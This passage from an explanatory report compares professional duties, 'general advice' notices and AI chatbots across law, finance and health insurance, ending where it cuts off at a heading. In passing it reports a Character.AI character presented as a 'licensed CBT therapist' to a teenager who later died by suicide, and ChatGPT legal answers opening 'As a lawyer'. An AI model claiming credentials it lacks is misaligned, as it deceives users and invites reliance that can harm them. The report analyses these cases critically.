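Upsolve agreed with the state that its volunteers would be practising law without a licence, which New York can punish as a crime, and did not claim that their advice was general information. In 2022 Judge Paul Crotty decided that the licensing law was content-based and would probably fail strict scrutiny, and he stopped the state from enforcing it against the programme while the case continued.

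The Second Circuit partly agreed in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), holding that New York's law regulated speech. The state had argued that the law regulated conduct, namely the work of applying legal knowledge to a client's facts before anyone speaks. The judges answered that the state would presumably not prosecute a volunteer who worked out the advice but never gave it to the client. The law applied only when the volunteer told the client.

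But they found the law content-neutral. It applied equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors, and it left everyone free to publish books and guides on any legal topic. It covered only speech with a particular "purpose, focus, and circumstance", namely advice to a particular client. The distinction between personalised advice and general information thus became part of the constitutional reasoning. New York could more easily justify restricting personalised advice because it left general information alone.

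The Second Circuit lifted the injunction and sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny. *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case in March 2026, finding that New York had a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation. *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported later that month that the justices would not review the Second Circuit's decision. Declining review does not mean they agreed with it.

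Upsolve's supporters have a reasonable objection to the content-neutral finding. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that New York makes a conversation a crime "based solely on its content". An official has to know what the pastor said to decide whether it was legal advice or ordinary conversation. The Second Circuit relied on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that a law can require officials to read a message and still be content-neutral. The supporters can cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court found that a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, including legal advice, was content-based.

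Groups that work with poor clients also disagreed about the programme. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* notes that legal aid organisations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups backed the state, while the NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice backed Upsolve.

New York can therefore require a licence even for free, scripted advice about one form. The Second Circuit did not decide how the First Amendment applies to drafting court papers or appearing in court, where the state has a stronger argument that it is regulating conduct rather than speech. A licensing law can still fail intermediate scrutiny, as the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, found in *Richwine v. Matuszak* in August 2025.

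### *Chiles*: talk therapy and the state's own relabelling

The Supreme Court decided the case of Kaley Chiles the day after it turned Upsolve away. Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses no drugs or physical techniques. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and those who broke it could be fined, put on probation or lose their licence. Chiles wanted to counsel young clients who asked for help changing their orientation or identity. The law did allow counsellors to offer acceptance and support, and to help someone through a gender transition. The lower courts had called the law a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under rational-basis review.

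Eight of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality", and that "the First Amendment is no word game". Here the state, not a firm, had relabelled the activity. The majority looked at what Chiles did, which was only to speak, and concluded that the law regulated speech. It also found the law viewpoint-based, because it allowed one view and forbade the other. The case went back to the lower courts for strict scrutiny, which the law is unlikely to survive.

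Colorado argued that states have always been able to forbid substandard care, and pointed to licensing, informed consent and malpractice laws. Gorsuch wrote that all three differ from Colorado's law. Licensing laws, he said, have traditionally set the qualifications people need and do not give states a right to dictate their opinions. Malpractice law restricts speech less because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor without proof that anyone was hurt. He added that when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder, Colorado's theory would have let a state ban counsellors from affirming gay clients.

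Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had ignored the purpose of the speech. Therapists treat patients by talking, and the medical profession broadly regards conversion therapy as ineffective and harmful to children. Colorado let Chiles defend the therapy in public and to her clients, and barred her only from performing it on minors. CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* quotes Jackson's warning that treatment by speech alone might become "effectively unregulatable", beyond the reach of licensing standards and malpractice suits.

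Jackson's warning seems too pessimistic about malpractice, given how Gorsuch distinguished it. A patient harmed by a careless "you can stop taking this drug" should still be able to sue. The warning has more force for medical boards, which discipline doctors partly to prevent harm. Much will depend on how a rule is written. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based law that took no side would raise "a different and more difficult question". A rule requiring doctors to ask about the dose before advising a patient to stop a drug takes no side, but a rule against ever advising patients to stop it probably does.

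*Chiles* did not decide who needs a licence to give advice. Chiles herself had one, and Colorado conceded that unlicensed "life coaches" could lawfully say what she wanted to say. The ruling still casts some doubt on the Second Circuit's reasoning, because Gorsuch described laws that regulate speech by "subject matter" as presumptively unconstitutional, and a ban on unlicensed legal advice can look like such a law.

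### *Garcia*: whether a chatbot's output is speech

Pastors and counsellors are plainly speakers, so courts have had to decide only what kind of law restricts them. With chatbots, courts must first decide whether the output is speech at all. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also with one presented as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued Character Technologies, which runs the platform, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

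In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech. The judge allowed this, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers, but the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how the two were alike. The judge thought a better guide was Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, in a 2024 case about social media, of whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". In refusing to dismiss the case early, she left open whether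 the output is protected.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this reasoning. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. There are good practical reasons to agree, since people use chatbots to find information and form opinions, and if the output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. The best argument on the other side is that free speech protects people who choose what to say, and nobody at the company chose these sentences or even knew about them. Barrett's question is hard to answer for a single reply, though developers do choose how a model behaves in general.

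The judge also held that the app was a product, which Garcia's product liability claims depended on, but only where those claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the characters expressed. Goldman calls that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction may help families like Garcia's, but it offers less to someone who complains that a chatbot gave the wrong dose, because the words themselves cause the harm. That person's case is closer to those of the readers who sued over a diet book or a mushroom guide.

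In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged that a higher court take up the question at once. The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case in January 2026, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) described the settlement as "in principle" and said it also covered other families.

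A company that persuaded a court that its output is speech might still need a licence to give advice. The advice in *Upsolve* was undoubtedly speech, and New York could still require a licence to give it. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, reads *Chiles* as stopping states from restricting AI recommendations by calling them "business conduct". That reading is persuasive for a law that bans a particular recommendation, but less so for a law that requires any person or AI system to have a licence before giving tailored advice, whatever the advice is.

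### Section 230: host or author

American internet companies also have a defence that doctors and lawyers lack when they advise someone in person. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 says that an online service is not to be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta, as Reason explains. A website where users swap medical tips has the same protection. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

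Those last words are the main difficulty for AI companies, because no user or outside website wrote the chatbot's reply. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* discusses their best answer, that a model only remixes text other people wrote. The article argues that this defense should fail where the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. A made-up dosing schedule would be an example.

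The companies' position is stronger when the chatbot passes on what someone else wrote. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google after an automatic search extract ran a man's name together with words from an unrelated child indecency case. A chatbot that accurately quotes a pharmacy's web page is doing something similar. It is probably closer to an author when it applies the page to a user's own symptoms, which is also when information starts to become advice.

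Trial judges have begun to draw lines of this kind. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that a federal court in California kept Section 230 protection for a platform that used AI to moderate posts, but found that Meta might lose it where its AI tools enhanced or revised advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that the judge in the 2026 ruling against Meta assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and made no findings of fact. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at that early stage. Blavin defended Character Technologies in *Garcia*, so he had little reason to exaggerate the trend.

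Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230, which an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that AI companies doubt it would work. AI companies may also find Section 230 awkward to combine with a free-speech defence, because a company using it argues that the words are someone else's, while the most natural First Amendment argument is that the words are the company's own. Goldman suggests that Character Technologies relied on its users' right to listen partly to avoid saying who was speaking.

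So far, almost all the rulings on whether chatbot output is speech, or falls under Section 230, have come from trial judges deciding whether a case can begin. In July 2026, the judge in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over Google's AI output again postponed the novel questions, according to Claims Journal (2026).

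## Studies of what happened to clients when the duty did not apply

Court rulings rarely show whether clients do worse when a provider avoids a duty. The ideal study would compare similar clients who bought the same service with and without the duty. Economists have come close to this for financial advice. In health insurance, auditors have counted wrong refusals, but they had no insurers bound by a doctor's duty for comparison. In law, most of the evidence is complaints.

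### Brokers on two sides of a state border

Brokers' duties depend partly on where they work, because state courts disagree about whether a broker is a fiduciary under judge-made law. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi used this disagreement in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019). From one large company's records, they compared sales of deferred annuities, which are insurance contracts for retirement saving, in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. People in these counties have much in common, so a difference in what brokers sold them probably came from the law.

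Where brokers owed the duty, customers got annuities with risk-adjusted returns about a quarter of a percentage point higher. These places had roughly 16 percent fewer brokerage firms, although total annuity sales did not clearly fall. Brokers may have recommended better products because of the duty, or the cost of complying may have driven out firms that sold worse ones. Economists tested both explanations in a model of the market and concluded that cost alone could not explain the pattern.

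This is the strongest evidence that the duty itself changes what clients get, but it comes from one company's annuities. A duty on recommendations of shares or funds might have a larger or smaller effect.

### Annuity sales around the 2016 rule

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers usually pay brokers a higher commission for selling a more expensive contract. The economists found that sales were four times as sensitive to the broker's interests as to the investor's.

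The economists then found that sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent around the time of the Labor Department's 2016 fiduciary rule. Sales came to depend more on what a contract cost the buyer, and insurers offered relatively more low-cost contracts. The economists estimated that investors were better off overall.

Firms therefore changed what they sold in response to a duty that never fully took effect. A comparison over time is weaker evidence than a comparison across a border, because other things in the annuity market may also have changed in 2016. Sales records also omit people who stopped getting advice and bought nothing.

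### The $17 billion estimate

The White House Council of Economic Advisers reviewed academic studies in *The Effects of Conflicted Investment Advice on Retirement Savings* (2015) and concluded that savers who received conflicted advice earned returns about 1 percentage point lower a year. It defined advice as conflicted if the adviser's pay depended on what the client did with the money, as a commission does. About $1.7 trillion in IRAs was in products that generally paid advisers this way, and 1 percent of that is $17 billion a year, the figure politicians quoted most.

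A loss of one percentage point a year compounds. Over 20 years, a $100,000 investment grows to about $320,700 at 6 percent and $265,300 at 5 percent, a difference of $55,400, or 17 percent. The Council's cautious estimate of half a point would cost this saver about $28,900. The quarter point from the border study would cost about $14,800 if it applied every year.

The border study's figure is so much smaller partly because the two estimates measure different things. Forbes' *An Inflated $17 Billion Talking Point From The DOL* explains that the Council relied on studies in which funds sold through brokers did worse than similar funds sold directly to investors. A fiduciary duty might close only part of that gap in performance. The Council also did not count a yearly percentage fee as a conflict, so it would have treated Denise's registered adviser as unconflicted, even though the adviser would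 earn about $3,000 a year if Denise moved her savings.

Within weeks, three economists at the consulting firm NERA criticized the estimate. They argued that the Council had given too little weight to what brokers do for clients, and that some of its data dated from the mid-1990s, before fund fees fell. They also pointed out that a figure it cited, that an adviser could earn $6,000 to $9,000 from a rollover, came from an interview with one person. In *Comments on a Review of a White House Report*, a reply on the Labor Department's website, Panis (2015) concedes the point about the interview and agrees that the Council did not put a value on brokers' services, but still finds the main conclusion sound. NERA had also complained that researchers could not always tell which funds brokers sold, and Panis answers that the resulting errors make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

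A 2014 study by Foerster and colleagues found that advisers led clients to hold 40 percentage points more of their money in risky assets such as shares. If shares earn 6 points a year more than safe assets, that adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points to a client's expected annual return, but fees took at least 2.5 points. NERA cited the gain, and Panis replied that it was only a reward for taking more risk and that clients could have had it without paying an adviser.

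Panis is right about an investor who would have bought shares anyway. But someone who would otherwise have kept everything in a savings account may need the adviser's push, and so gets something for the fee. The Council's estimate is a reasonable measure of what commission-based selling costs people who would have invested sensibly without it, but not of what a new duty would save everyone.

### Medicare Advantage refusals

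Medicare Advantage plans must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers, so an outside doctor can check a refusal against published rules. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, which gives them a reason to refuse care.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), examined random samples of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors read the medical records in some of them. The investigators estimated that the request had met Medicare's coverage rules in 13 percent of refusals to approve care in advance and 18 percent of refusals to pay for care already given. In some cases the insurer had added a condition of its own, such as an X-ray before a more advanced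 scan. In others it had asked for documents that were already in the file. Most of the wrong payment refusals came from human error, such as overlooking a document, or from badly programmed systems.

Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refused about 1,631 requests for advance approval in one week, or nearly 85,000 a year at the same pace, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*. The other 87 percent of refusals were consistent with the rules. Insurers refused only about 5 percent of all requests in 2018, and if that rate also held in the week studied, about one request in 150 was wrongly refused. The investigators did not check approvals, so their findings do not show how these errors compare with the number of times insurers paid for care that a patient did not need.

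### Appeals and reversals

Insurers look much worse in the data on appeals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 7.7 percent of requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

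An 80 percent reversal rate on appeal does not mean that 80 percent of all refusals are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and KFF notes that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document. In 2018 the inspector general's office reported that insurers had reversed about 75 percent of the refusals that were appealed, but four years later it estimated from a random sample that 13 percent of refusals were wrong.

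Two reports from June 2026 focus on patients who need further care in a facility after leaving hospital. They use June 2024 data from 19 insurers, which PALTmed (2026) says covered about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The table combines the inspector general's reversal rates with refusal rates and average traditional Medicare payments from KFF.

| Facility | Average payment per stay, 2023 | Requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
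|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 95% |

Insurers refused the most expensive care most often, which fits the suspicion that they refuse care to save money. But patients also have more alternatives to the most expensive facilities, such as a nursing facility in place of a long-term care hospital, and the lower reversal rates suggest that more of those refusals were defensible. The differences between insurers are harder to defend. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that some insurers reversed 14 percent of appealed rehabilitation refusals and others 86 percent. MedCity News' *OIG* (2026) reported that CVS refused 80 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72 percent and UnitedHealth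 71 percent.

For nursing facilities, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and providers appealed only 18 percent of refusals. Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers refused 120, people appealed about 22 of the refusals, and insurers reversed about 21. If every unappealed refusal was correct, about 17 percent of all refusals were wrong. If the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure was 95 percent. Appeals data cannot show where the true figure lies between the two, and the office has not published a random sample of these refusals.

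The same report found that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all nursing facility requests and refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent when insurers made the decision themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. NaviHealth developed nH Predict, the software at issue in the Minnesota lawsuit, but the figures do not show whether the software influenced these refusals.

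Appealing takes time even when the patient wins. *ICYMI*, from the nursing homes' trade association AHCA/NCAL, reported that people who appealed typically waited six days for a decision and that 17 percent waited ten days or more. The association's members lose money when insurers refuse admissions, but the waiting times come from the inspector general.

### The Senate investigation

To learn why insurers refused requests, which the inspector general's figures do not show, Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by the Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concluded that the companies had used advance review to raise profits by targeting costly care after hospital stays. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for this care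 about three times as often as they refused requests in general. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Axios (2024) noted that the company was automating the process at the time.

The documents are good evidence of motive, which an audit of files cannot provide. The evidence for a link with automation is weaker, because the staff had no comparison group of similar requests that people handled without the software.

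In 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led the investigation, and Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to the three companies. In their letter to Humana, included in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* from Blumenthal's office, they wrote that Humana's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose from 6.3 percent in 2022 to 13.5 percent in June 2024. The senators took this as a sign that little had changed since the staff report. But the June 2024 figure is from four months before that report, so it cannot show how Humana responded to it.

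### The plans with the least data

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports different figures from those for Medicare Advantage. It covers insurance that people buy for themselves on the federal website, and counts refusals after treatment. Insurers refused 19 percent of claims from providers in their networks. Customers appealed fewer than 1 percent of the refusals, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the refusals that were appealed. Only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity, so most of these refusals did not involve the sort of judgment that courts called medical in *Corcoran* and *Murphy*.

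Federal law also requires employers' plans to report these figures, but the government has not yet enforced the requirement. ERISA blocks most lawsuits over a reviewer's judgment in these plans, so researchers know least about the patients the coverage label affects most. The insurance figures show how often insurers make mistakes. None of them compares reviewers patients can sue for malpractice with those they can't, so they don't show whether a duty would reduce those mistakes.

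Review also has benefits that error counts leave out. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied low-income Medicare members whom the government had randomly assigned to drug plans. When a plan required advance approval for a drug, members used it 26.8 percent less. The rules saved about $96 in drug spending per member per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. Half of the people who did not get the drug took a related one, and half took nothing. Unlike the audits, the study used random assignment, but it measured the effect of having review, not of holding reviewers to a doctor's standard.

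### Complaints about unlicensed legal help

Researchers have no benchmark for judging a will that compares to a fund's returns or a Medicare coverage rule, so they have asked the people who enforce the ban on unlicensed practice what harm they see. Rhode's *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (1981) found that only about 2 percent of the matters bar committees handled in a year came from a customer and involved a specific injury. Rhode and Ricca repeated the survey in *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014), and most officials again reported few serious injuries or none.

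These surveys are poor evidence that injuries are rare, because clients may not notice a mistake and may not complain if they do. Even when Marketplace customers get a letter stating that the insurer has refused a claim, they appeal less than 1 percent of the time. An immigrant harmed by an unlicensed consultant may be afraid to contact a state agency.

Utah has better records. In 2020 its supreme court opened a regulatory "sandbox" that let approved companies offer legal services through nonlawyers or software, or under owners who were not lawyers, if they regularly reported what they had done. The state's reports have recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. Unlike the survey results, this is a rate, because the companies had to count their customers, but it still depends on customers noticing mistakes. The companies had also applied to take part and knew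 that the court could remove them, so their low rate does not show what would happen if anyone could sell legal advice after printing a notice.

*Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared solicitors with nonlawyer advice agencies that held the same kind of publicly funded contracts in England and Wales. The nonlawyers generally did better work, and the researchers concluded that specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. The agencies were unlicensed, but their contracts set quality standards, so they had some supervision.

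*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) describes a Massachusetts trial in which tenants facing eviction got either an offer of a lawyer for the whole case or more limited help. About two-thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with about a third of the second. In a similar trial in another Massachusetts court, the same researchers found no clear difference. Both trials assigned tenants at random, so they show the effect of offering more help. They cannot show what a licence adds, because lawyers helped both groups.

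### Clients who lose the service

If a duty makes a service more expensive, some providers may stop offering it to people with little money. The best-documented test is Britain's ban on most commissions for investment advice, which began in 2013. According to figures that NERA cited, advisers dropped about 310,000 clients in a year because their accounts were too small to be profitable, and turned away another 60,000. Panis objects that NERA left out the next figure in the same source, that advisers had gained 820,000 clients that year. The consultants who compiled the figures thought most of the dropped clients had probably found another adviser, but could not rule out that some had not. Fees also seem to have risen for some clients, partly because Britain raised the qualifications for advisers at the same time.

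American firms reported larger cutbacks in advice in response to the 2016 Labor Department rule. A 2017 Deloitte study for the securities industry's trade association surveyed 21 firms and found that just over half had limited or ended advice in commission accounts, affecting 10.2 million accounts. The association opposed the rule, and many of the customers could move to an account with a yearly fee or manage their own money. But the number is too large to dismiss, and someone who trades twice a decade is usually worse off paying a yearly fee.

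The border study found fewer firms but no clear fall in sales, which suggests that most people could still buy an annuity where brokers owed the duty. People lose more when legal help disappears, because a tenant with no one to explain the court papers may miss the hearing and lose the home, while a saver whose broker leaves can still buy a cheap index fund. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems.

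The usual fear about health insurance is that liability would raise premiums until employers cut coverage. When Congress debated bills between 1998 and 2001 that would have let patients sue their plans, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that allowing these suits would raise premiums by about 1 percent. Congress never passed the bills, so nobody has been able to test that forecast or see how employers would have responded.

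## Surveys and experiments on whether people understand the label

The best defence of notices such as "general advice only" is that customers who know a seller owes them no duty can compare prices, get a second opinion or go elsewhere. This defence holds only if customers understand the notice and can act on it. Researchers have tested both conditions, first with investors and more recently with people using chatbots.

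### What investors thought brokers owed them

In the autumn of 2007, the American research organisation RAND surveyed 654 households for the SEC. Respondents saw a list of services and obligations and marked which types of professional each one applied to (Hung, Clancy and colleagues, 2008, *Investor and Industry Perspectives on Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers*). Forty-nine percent said investment advisers were legally required to act in the client's best interest, and 42 percent said the same of brokers. Brokers generally had no such duty at the time, so the gap would have been much wider if respondents had known the law.

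The highest figure, 59 percent, was for "financial advisors or financial consultants". Both kinds of firm used those titles, which carried no duty of their own. Respondents most often gave "financial adviser" or "financial advisor" as the job title of the professional they dealt with. A firm that put that title on a broker's business card probably gained trust that "broker" would not have earned.

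The researchers also held six focus groups with 67 people, who saw even less difference between advisers and brokers. In these groups, 64 percent thought advisers had to act in the client's best interest and 63 percent thought brokers did. The titles still confused participants after they read fact sheets on each profession's usual titles, legal duties and pay. *Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (2008), a short summary of the study, adds that people blamed advertisements claiming "We do it all."

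The survey respondents were richer and better educated than Americans in general, so the public probably knew less than they did. Yet most were satisfied with their own professionals. That is weak evidence that ignorance of the rules did not harm the service, because many customers did not know what they paid. Of about 210 people who got advice from an individual professional, 41 put the yearly cost at zero.

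### The SEC's relationship form

The SEC later designed its short relationship form partly to clear up this confusion, and RAND tested a draft in 2018. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*, nearly 90 percent of 1,816 people surveyed said the form would help them make informed decisions, and 75 percent said it helped them understand key terms and conflicts of interest. But in interviews, people struggled to apply what they had read, and some had never heard the word "fiduciary".

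The Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report Regarding Investor Testing* explains the mismatch by noting that the 90 percent figure measured whether people thought they understood, not whether they did. The Consumer Federation of America concluded that most investors missed the difference between an adviser's fiduciary standard and a broker's best-interest standard. Together with AARP, which represents older Americans, and a coalition of financial planners, it also paid for separate tests. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) said these tests showed that the draft confused investors and might mislead them. The federation wanted tougher rules for brokers, and the association's members compete with brokers, but the objection about self-assessment is still sound.

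BenefitsPRO (2021) reported that SEC staff who reviewed the finished forms in use found many of them full of jargon. In a later experiment, though, people understood the two types of account better after reading the form, and they became more likely to choose a broker. That may have been sensible for anyone who trades rarely, but a customer can understand the difference between a commission and a yearly fee without realising that the duty differs too.

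### Australia's "general advice" warning

Australian law relies more directly on a notice, because a provider of general advice owes a customer little beyond the required warning. For *Financial advice* (2019), ASIC, the markets regulator, had a research agency show 2,545 adults two hypothetical conversations.

The survey described two conversations and asked what type of advice each was. In the first, a customer who has inherited $35,000 phones their bank. An employee warns that any advice "will not take into account your objectives, financial situation or needs". The customer says they overspend and have credit card debt, and asks for an account that would keep them from spending the inheritance. The employee says the bank usually recommends a term deposit to customers with a lump sum. In the second, a pension fund adviser asks a member about their income, balance and attitude to risk,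 then recommends a riskier investment option.

| Answer | Kai's call (general advice) | Pension fund call (personal advice) |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | 53% | 34% |
| Personal advice | 14% | 19% |
| A mix of both | 24% | 33% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |
| Not sure | 6% | 10% |

Only about half of respondents recognised general advice straight after reading the warning. Asked about Kai's responsibilities, 38 percent thought he had to act in their best interests, and the same share thought he had to consider their finances. Only 7 percent chose only the correct answer, that he had to help them understand the limits of the advice. Because everyone saw the warning, the survey cannot show whether people would have done worse without it.

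The answer the survey treats as correct is also open to doubt. Two years later the High Court classed Westpac's calls as personal advice, even though they opened with a similar statement. Kai's customer, like Westpac's, states an aim, and Kai suggests a product for it. A court might well call that personal advice too, and then the 38 percent who saw the call as wholly or partly personal understood it better than the survey's designers did.

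The agency also ran 34 interviews and four group discussions. Most participants understood the purpose of the warning once someone pointed it out, but only some said they would check whether the advice suited them. Others trusted the adviser not to recommend something harmful, or took the warning as a way for companies to "cover themselves", and one woman said she would "just gloss over it".

ASIC's *Findings from consumer research on 'general advice' label* (2021) reported that a new label alone was unlikely to prevent confusion. The regulator decided not to recommend a change, although two official inquiries had called for a better name.

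### A randomised test of "not your individual circumstances"

British researchers compared people who saw such a notice with people who did not. In *Reading between the lines* (2025), Almond, Hayes and colleagues asked 8,947 adults to imagine a message from their bank suggesting that they move spare cash into an investment portfolio. This was an early version of the "targeted support" that British firms can now offer. The full message included a sentence saying that the suggestion "does not fully consider your individual circumstances". Other versions left out that sentence, a list of the facts the bank had used, a reminder to consider the suggestion carefully, or all three.

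People answered 7.78 of 12 comprehension questions correctly on average, and none of these changes made a significant difference to the total. They also did not change how many people thought the bank meant the message as personalised financial advice. Of the people who got the full message, 51 percent thought so, compared with 40 percent of those who got general guidance and no suggestion. Some of the 51 percent had reason to think so, since the bank had used their age and savings.

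The list of facts in the message did help. People recalled 2.11 of 3 key items with the list and 1.93 when the researchers removed it. Unlike a general statement about "circumstances", a list also lets customers notice if the bank has left something out, such as a house deposit they need next month.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice can also affect the person who gives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had studied the jars up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers who were paid for high estimates suggested even higher values when they had to disclose this incentive. The estimators allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and earned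 less than estimators who were not told of the incentive.

The researchers suggested two reasons. Advisers who expect the client to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and advisers who have given a warning may feel entitled to be less careful.

The result has held up in part. The same team found it again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but people discounted biased advice better when they could see it beside unbiased advice. ASIC's interviewees likewise understood "general advice" better when they heard the term together with "personal advice". But Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported a different result in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could turn down the payment that created the conflict, and they did so more often when they had to disclose it.

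Disclosure therefore does not reliably backfire. It seems most useful when advisers can avoid the conflict and clients can compare the advice with something else, which a customer on the phone to one bank cannot do. These experiments also concern conflicts of interest. A "this is not advice" notice discloses no incentive, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how such a notice affects the firm that prints it.

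### Legal answers from ChatGPT and from lawyers

Chatbot users usually know they are not talking to a lawyer, which could make them more careful. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, ran three experiments with 288 people living in Britain. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum, and got a short answer to each from ChatGPT and from a British lawyer. Participants read nine answers of each kind and rated each from 1 to 9 for how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it.

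In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know who had written each answer rated their willingness to act on it. ChatGPT's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 people, who saw the author's identity above every answer, gave them 7.42 and 7.30, too close to count as a real difference. A second experiment, with 78 people who did not know who had written the answers, again favoured ChatGPT, by 7.08 to 6.82. The gaps are small, but people who saw the words "written by an LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind chatbots) were at least as willing to act on ChatGPT's answers as people who did not.

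A third experiment asked 110 new people to guess who wrote each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Nobody checked whether the answers were right, so it is unclear whether people's confidence was misplaced. ChatGPT and the lawyer gave conflicting answers about a council that had rejected a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying, while the lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material. The researchers could not say why people preferred ChatGPT, whose answers were shorter but used harder language. Three of its 18 answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". A person who wrote that without a licence would be holding themselves out as a lawyer.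 The words may have raised some ratings, and the researchers removed them only for the third experiment.

People may react differently to medical answers. Schneiders and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants rated medical advice as less reliable when they believed AI had helped produce it, even under a doctor's supervision.

### The Oxford trial

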